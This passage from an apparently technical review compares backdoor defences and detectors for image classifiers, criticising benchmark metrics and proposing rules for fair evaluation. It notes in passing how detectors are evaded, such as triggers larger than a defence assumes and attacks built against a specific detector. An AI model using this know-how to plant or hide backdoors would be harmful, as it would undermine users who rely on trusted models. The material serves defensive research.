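| None | 75% | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| Attention distillation (NAD) | 63% | 28% | 0.1% | 48% |
| Planted defensive backdoor (PDB) | 63% | 28% | did not finish | did not finish |
| Trap and Replace | 53% | 20% | 14% | 7% |
| I-BAU | 39% | 25% | 2% | 1% |
| Spectral signatures | 53% | 70% | 15% | 89% |
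| Metasift | 12% | 37% | 71% | 0.6% |

NAD and PDB gave the best balance on the two smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB kept clean accuracy at about 99% with an ASR below 10%. On CIFAR-100, both defences reduced the ASR to 1% or less for localised and additive triggers, so their average ASRs of 28% come mostly from harder attacks such as Narcissus. These results are encouraging for defending against patches, if they hold for larger ones.

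The ranking reverses on ImageNet-1K. PDB didn't finish within the ten-hour limit, and NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Metasift preserved accuracy and almost eliminated the attacks, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced clean accuracy to 12%. Its accuracy there was no better with unpoisoned training data, so the attacks can't be the cause.

Default settings may explain part of this reversal. Abad and colleagues ran each defence with the settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they are. A defender who tuned Metasift for CIFAR-100 might get a far better model. The table is a fair guide to how each defence performs with its default settings.

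NAD's ASR of 48% on ImageNet-1K probably has little to do with the backdoor. One of the averages behind it is 42.9%, or three sevenths, which would result if seven ruined networks each put every image in a single class, and for three of them that class happened to be the target. I-BAU's ASR of 1% doesn't show that it removed the backdoor, because its networks classified only 2% of clean images correctly.

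The paper's measure of consistency has a similar flaw. It averages how far a defence's ASR on each dataset lies from its mean over the datasets, so a lower score is better. A defence that left the ASR at 100% on every dataset would therefore get a perfect score of zero. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB scored best, although the first two badly damaged accuracy on ImageNet-1K and PDB failed there.

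The runs without poison show how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. On CIFAR-100, undefended networks averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 72% under PDB, 68% under NAD and 55% under Trap and Replace. A defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned has to accept that loss either way.

Results can vary considerably between runs. Abad and colleagues ran ten trials of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

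Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN were tested separately on ten poisoned models, using MNIST and CIFAR-100. UNICORN has no MNIST results because it couldn't process greyscale images without changes to its code. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks on several network designs but missed Narcissus. They did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other designs.

This part of the study is much weaker evidence than the rest. It tested only ten models, so even detecting all ten would be compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. All ten were poisoned, so the test gives no false positive rate. That is a serious gap for UNICORN, which flagged every clean network in the *BAN* comparison until Xu and colleagues changed its settings. Abad and colleagues also left UNICORN and Neural Cleanse out of their count of 2,798 completed experiments.

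### A larger comparison of detectors

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes the clean models that were missing. Its benchmark tests eight detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks, trained with the BackdoorBench code from Wu and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet. The poisoning rate was mostly 10%.

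Yu and colleagues' own detector, HTell, uses no images. It feeds random numbers into the last part of the network, which turns features into class scores, and measures how high each class scores. They argue that backdoor training enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to the target class, so random points land there more often. With ten classes, each might receive an average probability near 10% in a clean network, while the target class in a backdoored one might receive 60%.

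| Detector | TPR | FPR | Time per CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47% or 56% | 15% | 377 seconds |
| FeatureRE | 44% | 12% | 355 seconds |
| MM-BD | 35% | 19% | 16 seconds |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% | 177 seconds |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 0.008 seconds |

Neural Cleanse has two figures because the paper reports a total of 47%, but its results for the four datasets work out to about 56%.

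The results for BARBIE, which looks for anomalies in a network's latent representations, show why the FPR matters. Suppose 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have backdoors. BARBIE would catch about 9 of them but wrongly flag about 585 clean models, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. HTell would wrongly flag about 17 clean models, and roughly 37% of its warnings would be correct.

MM-BD's statistic doesn't include trigger area, but the detector missed about two thirds of the backdoors in this benchmark. The attacks included warps, clean-label poisoning and triggers that vary between images, so the average is weak evidence of how well MM-BD detects patches alone.

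Yu and colleagues also tested eight patches, which is the closest this benchmark comes to varying trigger size. On ResNet-18, MM-BD caught 25% of the backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 77.5% on traffic signs, while HTell caught 97% and 100%. MM-BD's results varied widely by patch. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoor with one patch on four of the five network designs, but only 4 of 20 with another. But the patches differed in position, colour and texture as well as size, so size may not explain the variation.

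HTell's lead is too large to be due to chance. It flagged 4 of the 232 clean models, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.7% to 4.3% for its false-positive rate. But its developers ran the test, and they calibrated HTell on 485 backdoored and 85 clean networks of the same designs as the test models. They used even more labelled networks to retune the other detectors' thresholds, and a buyer with one unfamiliar model has no such collection for either step.

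The comparison is also uneven because BARBIE only had to detect whether a model was backdoored, whereas the others also had to identify the target class. To save time on traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE only for the presumed target class. Neural Cleanse normally compares that class with all the others, so this isn't quite the usual method. The benchmark also covers only detectors, so it can't show whether a defender would do better to repair the model or filter its inputs.

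### Rules for a fair comparison

Testers should give every defence the same access and the same clean images. In a 2020 comparison by Veldanda and Garg, a generative defence reduced the ASR of a sunglasses trigger to 1.9%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 38.1%. But the generative defence needs the trigger's size and position in advance, whereas Neural Cleanse received only the target class. The generative defence also lowered clean accuracy from 97.9% to 77.6%. If a defence needs extra information, testers should report its result separately. They should also use each defence for the job its designers intended, which the comparison by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy may not have done with FLARE.

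Every defence should be tuned with equal effort, on attacks that don't appear in the final test. For the five square patches, the tester could tune each defence on 5×5 and 12×12 patches in separately trained networks, using the same number of trials. Default settings are acceptable if every defence uses them, but a tuned new method shouldn't be compared with untuned old ones. Repeated testing can also amount to tuning. TrojAI teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and adjust it to the score, so the organisers kept another set of hidden models to check for overfitting.

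The attacks need to be trained with several random seeds and more than one training recipe. Fine-pruning had removed a sunglasses backdoor in its original evaluation, but when Veldanda and Garg trained the network with different settings, the ASR after pruning was still 96%. The backdoor's neurons now responded to clean images too, so pruning couldn't single them out. In their tests, STRIP missed 10% of the images with sunglasses and all of the images with a Post-it note, a smaller trigger, at a 3% false-alarm rate. The two tests used different datasets and networks, so trigger size may not be the only reason for the difference.

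Running times are comparable only on the same hardware. The tester should also measure them on clean models, since Abad and colleagues found that some defences took longer when there was no backdoor, possibly because they kept searching for one. Memory can also be a limit, and some of Abad and colleagues' ImageNet-1K runs failed after using more than 300 GB.

A defence's score should include the runs it failed to finish. If a detector finishes on 10 of 20 backdoored models and catches 9, its TPR is 90% on the models it finished and 45% on all 20. The second figure is more useful to a defender with a deadline. Abad and colleagues leave a blank where a defence failed, so their averages may cover different networks for different defences. This might be why average accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 networks is higher with BadExpert, an input detector, than with no defence.

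The comparison should also include attackers who know the defence. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tested their detector against an attack designed to defeat it and reported promising results. They also built a more selective attack that significantly weakened a wide range of defences. For a defence that assumes a small trigger, the simplest adaptive test is to use a larger trigger, so the patch sizes tested should exceed any area limit in the defence's design.
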